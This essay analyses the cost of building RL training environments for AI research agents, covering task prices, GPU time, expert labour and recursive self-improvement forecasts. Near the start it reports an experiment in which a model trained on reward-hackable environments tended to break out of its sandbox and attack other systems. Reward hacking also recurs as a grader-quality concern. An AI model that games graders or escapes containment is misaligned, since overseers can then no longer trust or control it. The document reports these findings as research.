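Builders can spread the one-off costs over many tasks, and some of the software is free, such as Nvidia's open-source program for setting boundaries on agents. The results of attack tests become outdated sooner, because a sandbox that contained one model may not contain a stronger one.

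The work specific to each task is harder to share across tasks. One eight-hour offline attempt on a single GPU costs about $28, or $28,000 for 1,000 tasks. This is under 2% of the $1.8 million needed for a pass over the same tasks with 64 rollouts each. But if a person then spends two hours checking each task, that adds 2,000 hours, or about a working year.

Some tasks will also need to be repaired and checked again. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During that month, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration.

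Skipping these checks could make isolation harder. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the same model without this training misbehaved less. The training used an unusually high concentration of these environments, so the experiment can't show how much harm a few would do in an ordinary mixture. Even the new review process let some faulty environments through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

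## The experts who build the tasks, and the price of a task

Inventing a task and checking its grader both take a skilled person's time. Labs can hire people for this work or buy finished tasks from outside companies. But anyone who understands AI research well enough to build good research tasks could be doing research instead.

### What laboratories pay

The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. At $1,000 per task, a $400,000 contract would buy 400 tasks.

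Two founders of environment companies independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A company with five customers can therefore earn about as much by selling a task to all of them as by selling it exclusively to one. Barber and Denain don't say whether the $200–$2,000 range is for exclusive or non-exclusive sales, so some of the spread may come from this difference.

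Laboratories also buy whole environments. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that an imitation website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. One website can support hundreds of tasks, and if a builder gets 200 tasks from a $20,000 site, the site adds only $100 to the cost of each. A research codebase usually supports far fewer tasks, because each new question may need its own baseline and reference score.

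None of these prices is for a machine learning research task. There is some outside demand for such tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that researchers in different Google DeepMind teams drive its purchases of environments and are particularly interested in tasks related to machine learning. Prime Intellect, which runs an open collection of environments, has offered bounties for AI research tasks such as the NanoGPT speedrun. But Barber and Denain give AI research as an example of a field where laboratories have good reason to build their own tasks, because they already have the expertise, avoid paying a supplier's profit margin, and don't reveal what they are training their models to do.

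Engineers' pay gives a rough estimate of the cost of building a research task by hand. Mechanize advertises salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for engineers who build environments. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, citing RuntimeWire, reports that one Mechanize engineer takes about a week to build a task and spends most of that time on the grader. At $350,000 a year and 50 working weeks, the salary cost is $7,000 per task, excluding computing, management and abandoned ideas.

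Research tasks could easily take longer. Experts spent 568 hours attempting RE-Bench's seven environments, only to measure human performance. At the same hourly pay, that time would cost about $14,000 per environment. A company that spent this much on a task would have to charge well over $2,000 for it or sell it to many customers.

### Mechanize's argument against cheap tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that laboratories should pay more for each task because running it costs so much. They start from the price of Grok 4, a model from xAI, which was then $15 per million tokens of output. They estimate that difficult tasks already took about 100,000 tokens per rollout and that this would grow to 500,000 within a year. With groups of 64 rollouts, the group size they attribute to DeepSeek-R1, each use of a task would cost

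500,000 × ($15 ÷ 1,000,000) × 64 = $480

Laboratories reuse tasks in experiments and later training runs, and five uses bring the cost of running a task to the $2,400 mentioned earlier. Erdil and colleagues argue that a laboratory spending this much to run a task shouldn't pay only $100 to buy it, because a poor task would waste most of the compute. They predicted that within about a year, laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task to train their flagship models. All three work at Mechanize, which sells such tasks.

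The $2,400 estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. The token price includes a profit margin, and it reflects what a laboratory gives up only if customers would otherwise have bought the same computing capacity. If the true cost is a third of the price, each use costs $160. Groups may also be much smaller than 64 rollouts. A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog suggests four to eight, and several projects that trained research agents used four or eight. With eight rollouts and a third of the token price, one use costs $20 and five uses cost $100. Many training tasks are also shorter than 500,000 tokens.

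The estimate also leaves out the text the agent reads, the updates to its weights and the hardware inside the environment, so it is too low. For a research task, the hardware matters most. At the rental price used earlier, one GPU for each of 64 eight-hour rollouts adds about $1,790 per use of the task. With Mechanize's token cost, the total is $2,270.

Even an accurate compute figure doesn't settle what a task should cost. Suppose half of all $200 tasks are broken, compared with a tenth of all $2,000 tasks. If the laboratory never notices, it spends this much for each sound task:

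(price + compute for five uses) ÷ share of tasks that are sound

If it notices the broken tasks after the first use and drops them, it avoids four of the five wasted uses. The table gives the total cost per sound task in each case.

| Type of task | Compute per use | $200 tasks, faults unnoticed | $2,000 tasks, faults unnoticed | $200 tasks, broken ones dropped | $2,000 tasks, broken ones dropped |
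|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 8 rollouts | $60 | $1,000 | $2,560 | $760 | $2,530 |
| Software, 64 rollouts | $480 | $5,200 | $4,890 | $3,280 | $4,680 |
| Research, 64 eight-hour rollouts | $2,270 | $23,100 | $14,800 | $14,000 | $13,800 |

With small groups, the cheap software tasks are better value even if nobody notices the faults. With groups of 64, the expensive ones are slightly better value, but only if the faults go unnoticed. Expensive research tasks save more than a third of the cost if the faults go unnoticed, and save nothing if the laboratory catches them early. Mechanize's argument is therefore more convincing for research tasks than for software tasks, which are its main business.

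The example counts only broken tasks. Erdil and colleagues also expect cheap tasks to teach less and to cover a narrower range of skills, which would be another reason to pay more. A laboratory can easily spot a task that no rollout passes, but a task whose grader can be fooled is harder to notice because agents score well on it. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality.

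### How the forecast turned out

Erdil and colleagues forecast a price of "a few thousand dollars" within the year ending in August 2026. About halfway through that year, Barber and Denain's interviewees still gave $2,000 as the top of the usual range, which is below the forecast. However, the forecast was about flagship models, while the interviews covered the whole market.

Later evidence suggests some suppliers charge much more. Inc. Russia reports that Halluminate, a company with nine employees that builds simulated financial work for agents, claims annualised revenue of over $50 million. At $2,000 per task, that would mean 25,000 sales a year. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says four large American laboratories are paying customers. Even if all four bought every task, the company and its outside experts would have to produce more than 6,000 new tasks a year. It seems more likely that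 Halluminate charges well over $2,000 for much of its work, but the revenue figure is self-reported and isn't enough to work out the price of a task.

In August 2026, Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, according to The Next Web. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes a non-exclusive licence for the technology and jobs at Google for some of Mechanize's experts in evaluating and developing models. Mechanize had about 35 employees. The proposed sum shows how much Google valued this expertise, but it is a poor guide to the price of a task because it could cover licence fees, salaries and payments to investors.

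Erdil and colleagues also predicted that laboratories would move away from automatically generated tasks and low-paid contractors, towards full-time experts who spend months on the work. The prediction about generated tasks looks wrong so far. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, and they expect other laboratories to use automated methods too. Xiaomi's agents generate tasks from existing code, and by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. There is also still a market for standard products, such as Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, a set of ready-made environments and coding tasks that the company can deliver within weeks.

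Total spending on environments is large but far below spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments over the next year, which would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. They put OpenAI's projected research and development compute for 2026 at about $19 billion. The figures come from different companies, and OpenAI's includes much more than reinforcement learning, but a laboratory would have to spend many times more on tasks to match its compute budget. A laboratory can buy more compute from an established industry, but it would need to organise many more people to expand the supply of good tasks.

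### Quality control and the right skills

One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work is much harder than finding qualified people, and that maintaining quality during growth is the main bottleneck. A researcher at a newer laboratory described having to motivate contractors, verify their work and make sure they weren't just having a language model do it. Good supervisors for this work are also hard to find.

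The larger data companies help by supplying people quickly. Kourabi and Patel describe a common arrangement in which software engineers build the environment, while specialists such as doctors, lawyers or accountants design the tasks, write expected solutions and decide what the grader should reward. The specialists' contracts usually last at least three months.

Barber and Denain's interviewees thought machine learning skill mattered less for building tasks than knowledge of the subject and skill at prompting models. One said that a heavy user of Claude Code might know the limits of current models better than an AI researcher. Another thought the best candidates were people who had created benchmarks that others use. Mechanize seems to agree that machine learning skill matters less. Its postings for a *Software Engineer* and a *Senior Software Engineer* make each engineer responsible for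 a task from the first idea to the finished grader, and neither requires previous machine learning experience.

This lets many more people build ordinary coding tasks, but it helps less with machine learning research tasks. A heavy user of coding agents may notice that an agent gives up too early or trusts a faulty log, but it takes someone who has trained models to tell whether a 0.02 drop in loss is a real improvement, a lucky seed or the effect of a learning-rate schedule. Laboratories employ many such people, but these people also run the laboratories' own experiments.

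### When 20 engineer-years are worth spending

Suppose a laboratory wants 1,000 research tasks and each takes an engineer 40 hours to build. That is 40,000 hours, or 20 engineer-years at 2,000 hours a year. At $350,000 per engineer-year, the salaries come to $7 million. One pass over the tasks with 64 eight-hour rollouts per task costs about $1.8 million in GPU time, and five passes cost about $9 million.

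A leading laboratory can afford the salaries. It also has to give up whatever those people would otherwise have produced. If an engineer-year spent on tasks replaces an average year of research, the tasks pay for themselves when the trained agent raises other researchers' output by at least

engineer-years spent ÷ (number of researchers using the agent × years of use)

With 500 researchers using the agent for a year, the break-even gain is 20 ÷ 500, or 4%. With 50 researchers, it is 40%. If the laboratory also trains its next model on the tasks, making them useful for a second year, the break-even gains fall to 2% and 20%. A large laboratory therefore has much more reason to build its own tasks than a small one, which may do better to buy them or use public ones.

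Only the gain over training on the laboratory's existing tasks counts, and it also has to cover the cost of the training compute. Some researchers are worth far more than the average. If one of the 20 would have found a method that made every training run 10% cheaper, keeping that person on research would probably have been the better choice.

The laboratory can reduce this loss by dividing the work. If a researcher spends four hours on each task choosing the problem and approving the grader, and an engineer does the other 36 hours, the 1,000 tasks take two researcher-years and 18 engineer-years. A laboratory with 500 researchers then needs a gain of only 0.4% to replace the lost research time, although it must still count what the engineers could have done instead.

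Laboratories don't publish how many hours their experts spend on each kind of work, but job postings suggest that the two kinds overlap. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* describes a team that decides what future agents should be able to do, builds the training signal and runs the experiments. Someone in that job who spends a week repairing a grader loses a week of experiments. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is also building its own team to produce human data. This should save it some suppliers' fees, but it also gives OpenAI more people to manage.

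Pay also suggests competition for the same people. Mechanize offers $500,000 for a research engineer who builds tests for misaligned behaviour, and at most $400,000 for its ordinary environment builders. People with research skills can apparently earn more even within a company that specialises in environments. However, one company's advertisements are weak evidence, and the salaries they list exclude the value of shares and bonuses.

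### Whether the shortage will last

Models already do much of the work of building environments. In ML-AutoResearch, GPT-5 wrote and debugged the starter code and evaluators without supervision. Mechanize tells applicants that they will write little code themselves and will mostly direct coding agents, which implement features, write tests and analyse other agents' attempts at the tasks. Another environment company has advertised on Y Combinator's website for a *Senior Software Engineer* to build agents that create and check environments.

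People still choose most of the tasks and do much of the checking. At Mechanize, quality assurance usually takes longer than any other phase of building a task. The Y Combinator posting calls for "philosophical thinking" about what makes a task good and fair. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that people wrote most rubrics, though some companies were trying to have models write them. Claude Opus 5 has since drafted the rubrics for Lee and colleagues' tasks under the scientists' direction.

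Suppose a person spends four of the 40 hours choosing the problem, 24 writing and debugging the code, and 12 checking the task. If models take over all the coding, 1,000 tasks need 8 engineer-years instead of 20. The same staff can then produce 2.5 times as many tasks, but faster models would not raise that number, because each task still takes 16 hours of a person's time.

Checking then takes up three-quarters of the remaining time, so automating it would help most. If a model reviewed every task and people checked only the 10% it flagged, the total would fall to 5,200 hours, or 2.6 engineer-years, and most of that would go to choosing problems. But this only works if the model flags nearly all the faulty tasks and people act on the warnings. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

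Anthropic has seen a similar shift across the whole company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck for agents' output. By August, agents were working six hours interactively for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers began to emphasise judgement more and technical knowledge and implementation less.

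The shortage of people who implement ideas may therefore be easing while the shortage of people with good judgement continues. According to the same study, as reported in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, and about a third of machine learning managers surveyed in April said they were hiring less because of AI. These figures cover all kinds of work at one company that uses AI unusually heavily, so they are only indirect evidence about environment building.

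Demand has also grown quickly. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a Scale AI manager who said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. The same number of experts could build more tasks if each took less time, but useful tasks are also getting harder.

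Halluminate's Wu estimates that environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving the best models. Over two years, that is an eight- to sixteenfold increase. If expert time grew in proportion, a task that now takes 40 hours to build would take 320 to 640. To keep it at 40 hours, automation would have to cut the human time needed for a given level of complexity by 88–94%. Wu sells environments and is describing financial work, so research tasks may not follow the same trend. But as agents improve, builders of research tasks also have to find harder problems, and someone has to be able to tell whether an agent has really solved them.

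## Whether environment costs slow the software feedback loop

The software feedback loop depends on AI researchers that keep getting better. If training them takes more and more labour, hardware and time, the loop could slow down even though each agent is better than the last. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems become better researchers by training on longer research tasks.
2. Longer tasks take more expert time to build, more GPU time to run and more waiting before a score arrives.
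3. The supply of these inputs grows more slowly than the agents improve.
4. Each further improvement therefore takes longer, and the loop slows.

Long tasks clearly cost more. It is less clear that better researchers need them, or that the inputs grow too slowly.

### Whether better researchers need longer tasks

METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed on the NanoGPT speedrun took people roughly 16 hours, according to The Decoder, though METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. An agent gets little practice at abandoning bad ideas if each training attempt has room for only one or two ideas.

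METR also had six AI models work on the problem independently, starting from code that people had already heavily optimised. Each could spend up to $10,000 on compute, but they made only small contributions. If each attempt at a mature research problem needs that much compute, a group of eight could cost $80,000, and the differences between the attempts might still be too small to distinguish from noise.

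Training on shorter episodes can still help with long attempts. The AceGRPO agent trained on single steps, then won nearly twice as many medals in 12-hour attempts, although most of the gain came from writing a better first program. One of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that share skills, so that practice on one helps with others. Such transfer seems more likely for engineering than for judgement. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two papers but drew conclusions that its experiments couldn't support.

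A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether an agent would need month-long environments to learn month-long work. It probably would not, because researchers usually measure task length by how long a skilled person would take. An agent can write in minutes what takes a person a day, so its rollout can be much shorter. But a training run takes as long whether a person or an agent starts it, so the time saved depends on how much of the month is spent running experiments.

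### How fast the inputs grow

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months, which is about an eightfold increase each year. Attempts in training are also getting longer, though perhaps not as fast. Erdil and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount of text that agents produce per task grows fivefold each year.

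*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the inputs grow. The number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Both rates are well below eightfold. However, algorithms also improve, and by one estimate the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. Together, more chips and better algorithms would allow about ten times as much of the same work each year.

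The inputs could therefore keep up if laboratories used all of these gains to run the same experiments faster, but they won't, because they also want to train larger models and serve more customers. Whether research environments fall behind depends largely on how much of the growth goes to those environments.

### Money, labour and time

A shortage of money, a shortage of experts and a long wait for results need different remedies. Money is the easiest to measure. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments, and OpenAI's research and development compute is projected to cost $19 billion in 2026. The two companies differ in size, but one with OpenAI's compute budget could spend another $1 billion on environments by giving up about 5% of that compute.

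Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), calculates that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. If a laboratory bought 100,000 research tasks at the higher price and ran 64 eight-hour rollouts per task at $3.49 per GPU-hour, one pass would cost about $180 million in GPU time and five passes about $900 million. Buying the tasks and running five passes would together take about a tenth of a $19 billion budget.

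If the rollouts were eight times as long, five passes would cost $7.2 billion, or 38% of the same budget. The budget would probably have grown by then, since OpenAI's was projected to double in 2026. But money would become a serious constraint if rollouts kept lengthening at that rate and the laboratory kept using as many.

Expert labour is harder to buy quickly. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. But better agents can take over more of this work, so AI progress eases the shortage.

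The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Environment builders face the same problem when they automate other work but still need people to check tasks and graders.

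When an experiment takes eight hours, only faster experiments or training methods that need fewer complete attempts can shorten the wait. Spending more money or automating environment construction cannot make the experiment finish sooner.

### If task length doubles every four months

A small model shows how quickly the waiting could grow. It assumes that:

- a rollout now takes eight hours on one GPU, nearly all of it spent running experiments
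- rollouts have to lengthen in proportion to the tasks agents can do, so they double every four months
- each update waits for 64 new rollouts, which run at the same time
- a month has 720 hours, and the update itself takes no time
- each rollout continues to use one GPU

The last two columns add the assumption that algorithmic improvements make experiments three times as fast each year, and that the laboratory keeps the experiments the same size instead of making them more ambitious.

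| Months from now | GPU-hours per rollout, same speed | Updates per month, same speed | GPU-hours per rollout, faster experiments | Updates per month, faster experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 90 | 8 | 90 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 11 | 65 |
| 8 | 32 | 23 | 15 | 47 |
| 12 | 64 | 11 | 21 | 34 |
| 24 | 512 | 1.4 | 57 | 13 |

The 200 updates that now take 67 days would take 533 days in a year's time, or 178 days with the faster experiments. A single 14-fold speed-up, like the one SandMLE achieved with tiny datasets, would offset about 15 months of growth in task length.

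Asynchronous training could keep up the pace for longer. To make 90 updates a month with 64-hour rollouts, a laboratory would need to run rollouts on 512 GPUs instead of 64, which would cost about $1.3 million a month. A leading laboratory could easily afford that, but a frontier run might use a thousand times as many rollouts, which would cost about $1.3 billion a month.

The delay would then make the training data outdated. If the model is updated every eight hours, a 64-hour rollout comes from a model that is eight versions old by the time the rollout is scored, and a 512-hour rollout comes from one that is 64 versions old. If the experiments in the 512-hour rollouts had to run one after another, the first score would take at least three weeks, regardless of the number of GPUs.

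The least certain assumption is that rollouts must lengthen in proportion to the tasks. A project with 40 eight-hour experiments uses 320 GPU-hours, but if they run in five rounds of eight parallel experiments, it takes 40 hours. The waiting time depends on how many experiments need an earlier result before they can start. Agents that build on their own findings, as those in *Athanor* did, run more of these dependent experiments than agents that search over settings.

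The model also assumes that the agents' work does not affect how fast experiments run. In a working feedback loop, the agents would find ways to train models faster, which would shorten their successors' rollouts.

### Whether the trend already includes these costs

Environment builders have good reason to call tasks a constraint. Barber and Denain describe creating them as "a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities", because extra compute for reinforcement learning is largely wasted without varied, good tasks. Erdil and colleagues argue for expensive tasks on the same grounds, and expect spending per task to rise in proportion to the compute used on it. These arguments give laboratories a reason to spend more on tasks, but they don't show that laboratories will be unable to do so.

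Greenblatt was answering people who expected progress to jump once laboratories replaced poor environments with good ones. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 and would continue to do so. In his view, the steady trend in AI capabilities is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which looks dramatic to the people who made it, so progress would have fallen below the trend without better environments. A company that puts more effort into environments also takes that effort from other work that may be nearly as useful.

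The same reasoning counts against predicting that environment costs will slow progress. Laboratories have been paying these costs for some time, and the trend has continued. To expect a slowdown, one needs a reason to think the costs will rise faster than before or the means to pay them will grow more slowly.

There are two plausible reasons. First, the tasks behind the earlier trend were mostly maths and coding, which take little compute to run, whereas research tasks add hours of GPU time to each attempt. Second, Greenblatt notes that the trend relied on exponentially growing effort. A software feedback loop on a fixed stock of hardware wouldn't have that growth in compute, so its agents would have to compensate with better algorithms.

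Environments may also need replacing more often than other advances. Greenblatt expects that, compared with other kinds of algorithmic progress, progress in generating training data will carry over less well to models several years later. A better optimiser can stay useful for years, but a model stops learning from a task once it always passes it.

### Agents that build environments for their successors

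*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* presents environments generated by agents as the way around the shortage of handwritten tasks. If agents can generate good environments, each generation could help train the next. Greenblatt accepted that this cycle could accelerate progress, but he expected the effect to be gradual because agents would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone.

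He guessed that engineers take a few days to make a new class of high-quality environments, so an agent doing this mostly alone would need to complete 24-hour tasks with at least 80% reliability. In September 2025, he expected agents to reach that level in perhaps three years. Anthropic's backlog of unchecked environments in spring 2026 fits his expectation that much of the benefit would come before full autonomy.

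Agents that build environments would also save a smaller share of the total cost as tasks lengthen. In the earlier example, each task costs $10,000 to buy and about $9,000 to run five times, with 64 eight-hour rollouts each time. If agents built the task for free, the total would fall by about half. With 64-hour rollouts, running the task would cost about $72,000, and free construction would save about 12%. The saving would be larger if longer tasks also cost more to build.

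Agents could help more by designing environments that need few resources to run. For example, they could build small experiments that preserve the important features of a larger one, or choose starting points that skip the routine part of a project. This takes better judgement than producing more tasks of the same kind, because the designer has to know which shortcuts would change what the trained agent learns.

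### Learning from the laboratory's own work

Real work could replace some of the purpose-built tasks. According to a talk published by AI Engineer, developers trained Cursor's Composer model and OpenAI's Codex inside a scaffold that represents the product people use. Barber and Denain write that companies such as Cursor can turn user data into training tasks. AI laboratories have similar data from their own researchers.

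This would save the work of choosing a question, which a researcher has already done, and would use no extra GPU time, because the laboratory wants the experiments' results anyway. This kind of work is also plentiful. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Over a month, that is 21.6 million hours of agent work, equivalent to 2.7 million eight-hour rollouts. The 200 updates in the model above use only 12,800 rollouts.

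The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because much of the internal work is engineering, and most of it has no grader. Agents also usually do each piece of real work only once, so there is no group of attempts to compare, and repeating the work eight times would bring back the GPU costs. A laboratory could instead train agents to imitate the best examples, or reward them for changes that staff accepted and kept. But acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, and it can come long after the model has changed.

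Records of real work may be most useful for showing where an agent needed help. If a researcher stopped the agent halfway through a long project and redirected it, a builder could turn that moment into a short task with a known better choice. The agent would then practise that decision without repeating the whole project.

### What laboratories measured in 2026

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is one of the most detailed public measures of how much research AI now does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that the index uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led at least 90% of the work, but wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic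 measured.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated it was. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that having AI judge AI's work carries risk.

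The index is weak evidence about environments. It rose despite Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its production environments, but staff may have learned to delegate more to models that Anthropic had already trained. A small improvement could also move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads", so the increase doesn't measure how much better the agents became.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

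High-level planning also made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. This supports the view that long-term judgement is the harder part to train, but it doesn't show that a lack of long-horizon training environments caused the weakness. Researchers may prefer to do this planning themselves.

The same publication contains more direct evidence that an interruption to environments can hold up training even when a laboratory has plenty of GPUs. When OpenAI shut down and then restricted its training containers after the July incident, compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work.

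In August, OpenAI added restrictions for Astra. Over the next week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by another 59%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. Environment limits may therefore shift a laboratory's compute to other training before they reduce the total, though that training may contribute less to better research agents.

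### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to its own development is already enough to keep progress accelerating without more outside inputs, such as extra staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithms > 1

They estimate the first at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency each roughly tripled every year. They use 6.5 for the last, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, and the condition holds only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

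Anthropic's engineers reported that an early version of Claude Mythos made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16-point rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 and got about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the gain per point may be lower, but they expect it to increase as AI improves.

The calculation doesn't include environment costs, even though the full model treats data as a possible bottleneck. If a shortage of research environments reduced the response of capability to algorithms from 6.5 to 5, each point would have to raise research effort by 20% instead of 15%. Environment costs could therefore weaken the loop, but the estimate falls short even without them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI systems could help design better environments, which would strengthen the loop.

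Their method also shows roughly how much compute is worth diverting to research environments. If a laboratory spends efficiently, a 1% change in an input changes research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If the other two-thirds goes to compute for experiments, and the laboratory moves 10% of that compute into environments, its research effort falls by about 7%.

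At 9% per ECI point, the training makes up for the lost experiments if it improves the agent by 0.8 points more than they would have. For comparison, Opus 4.8 scored one point above Opus 4.7. If the engineers were only twice as productive instead of four times, the agent would need an extra 1.6 points. The training could well be worth the GPUs it takes from other research.

The condition doesn't depend on how long a round of improvement takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the length of the development cycle separately from the strength of the feedback. Suppose each cycle makes research 20% faster. After a year, research would be 73% faster with three cycles and 44% faster with two. Waiting for long rollouts could slow the loop this way without stopping the improvements from compounding.

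Two of the economics paper's authors say in a note for METR (2026) that limits on data, compute or experiments could end an acceleration, but that the evidence for each limit is not overwhelming. They don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Newer evidence suggests that progress has already sped up. In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic based on internal data and interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and development. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

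The study also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which suggests that environment costs are not yet slowing progress severely. They could still be slowing it mildly. The faster pace also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, since Anthropic's hardware and staff may have grown over the same period.

Anthropic redacted the discussion of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the analysis that matters most here. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could help others go faster. He also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Longer research tasks might teach agents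 to make those contributions, but the published findings don't show whether a shortage of such tasks is holding agents back.
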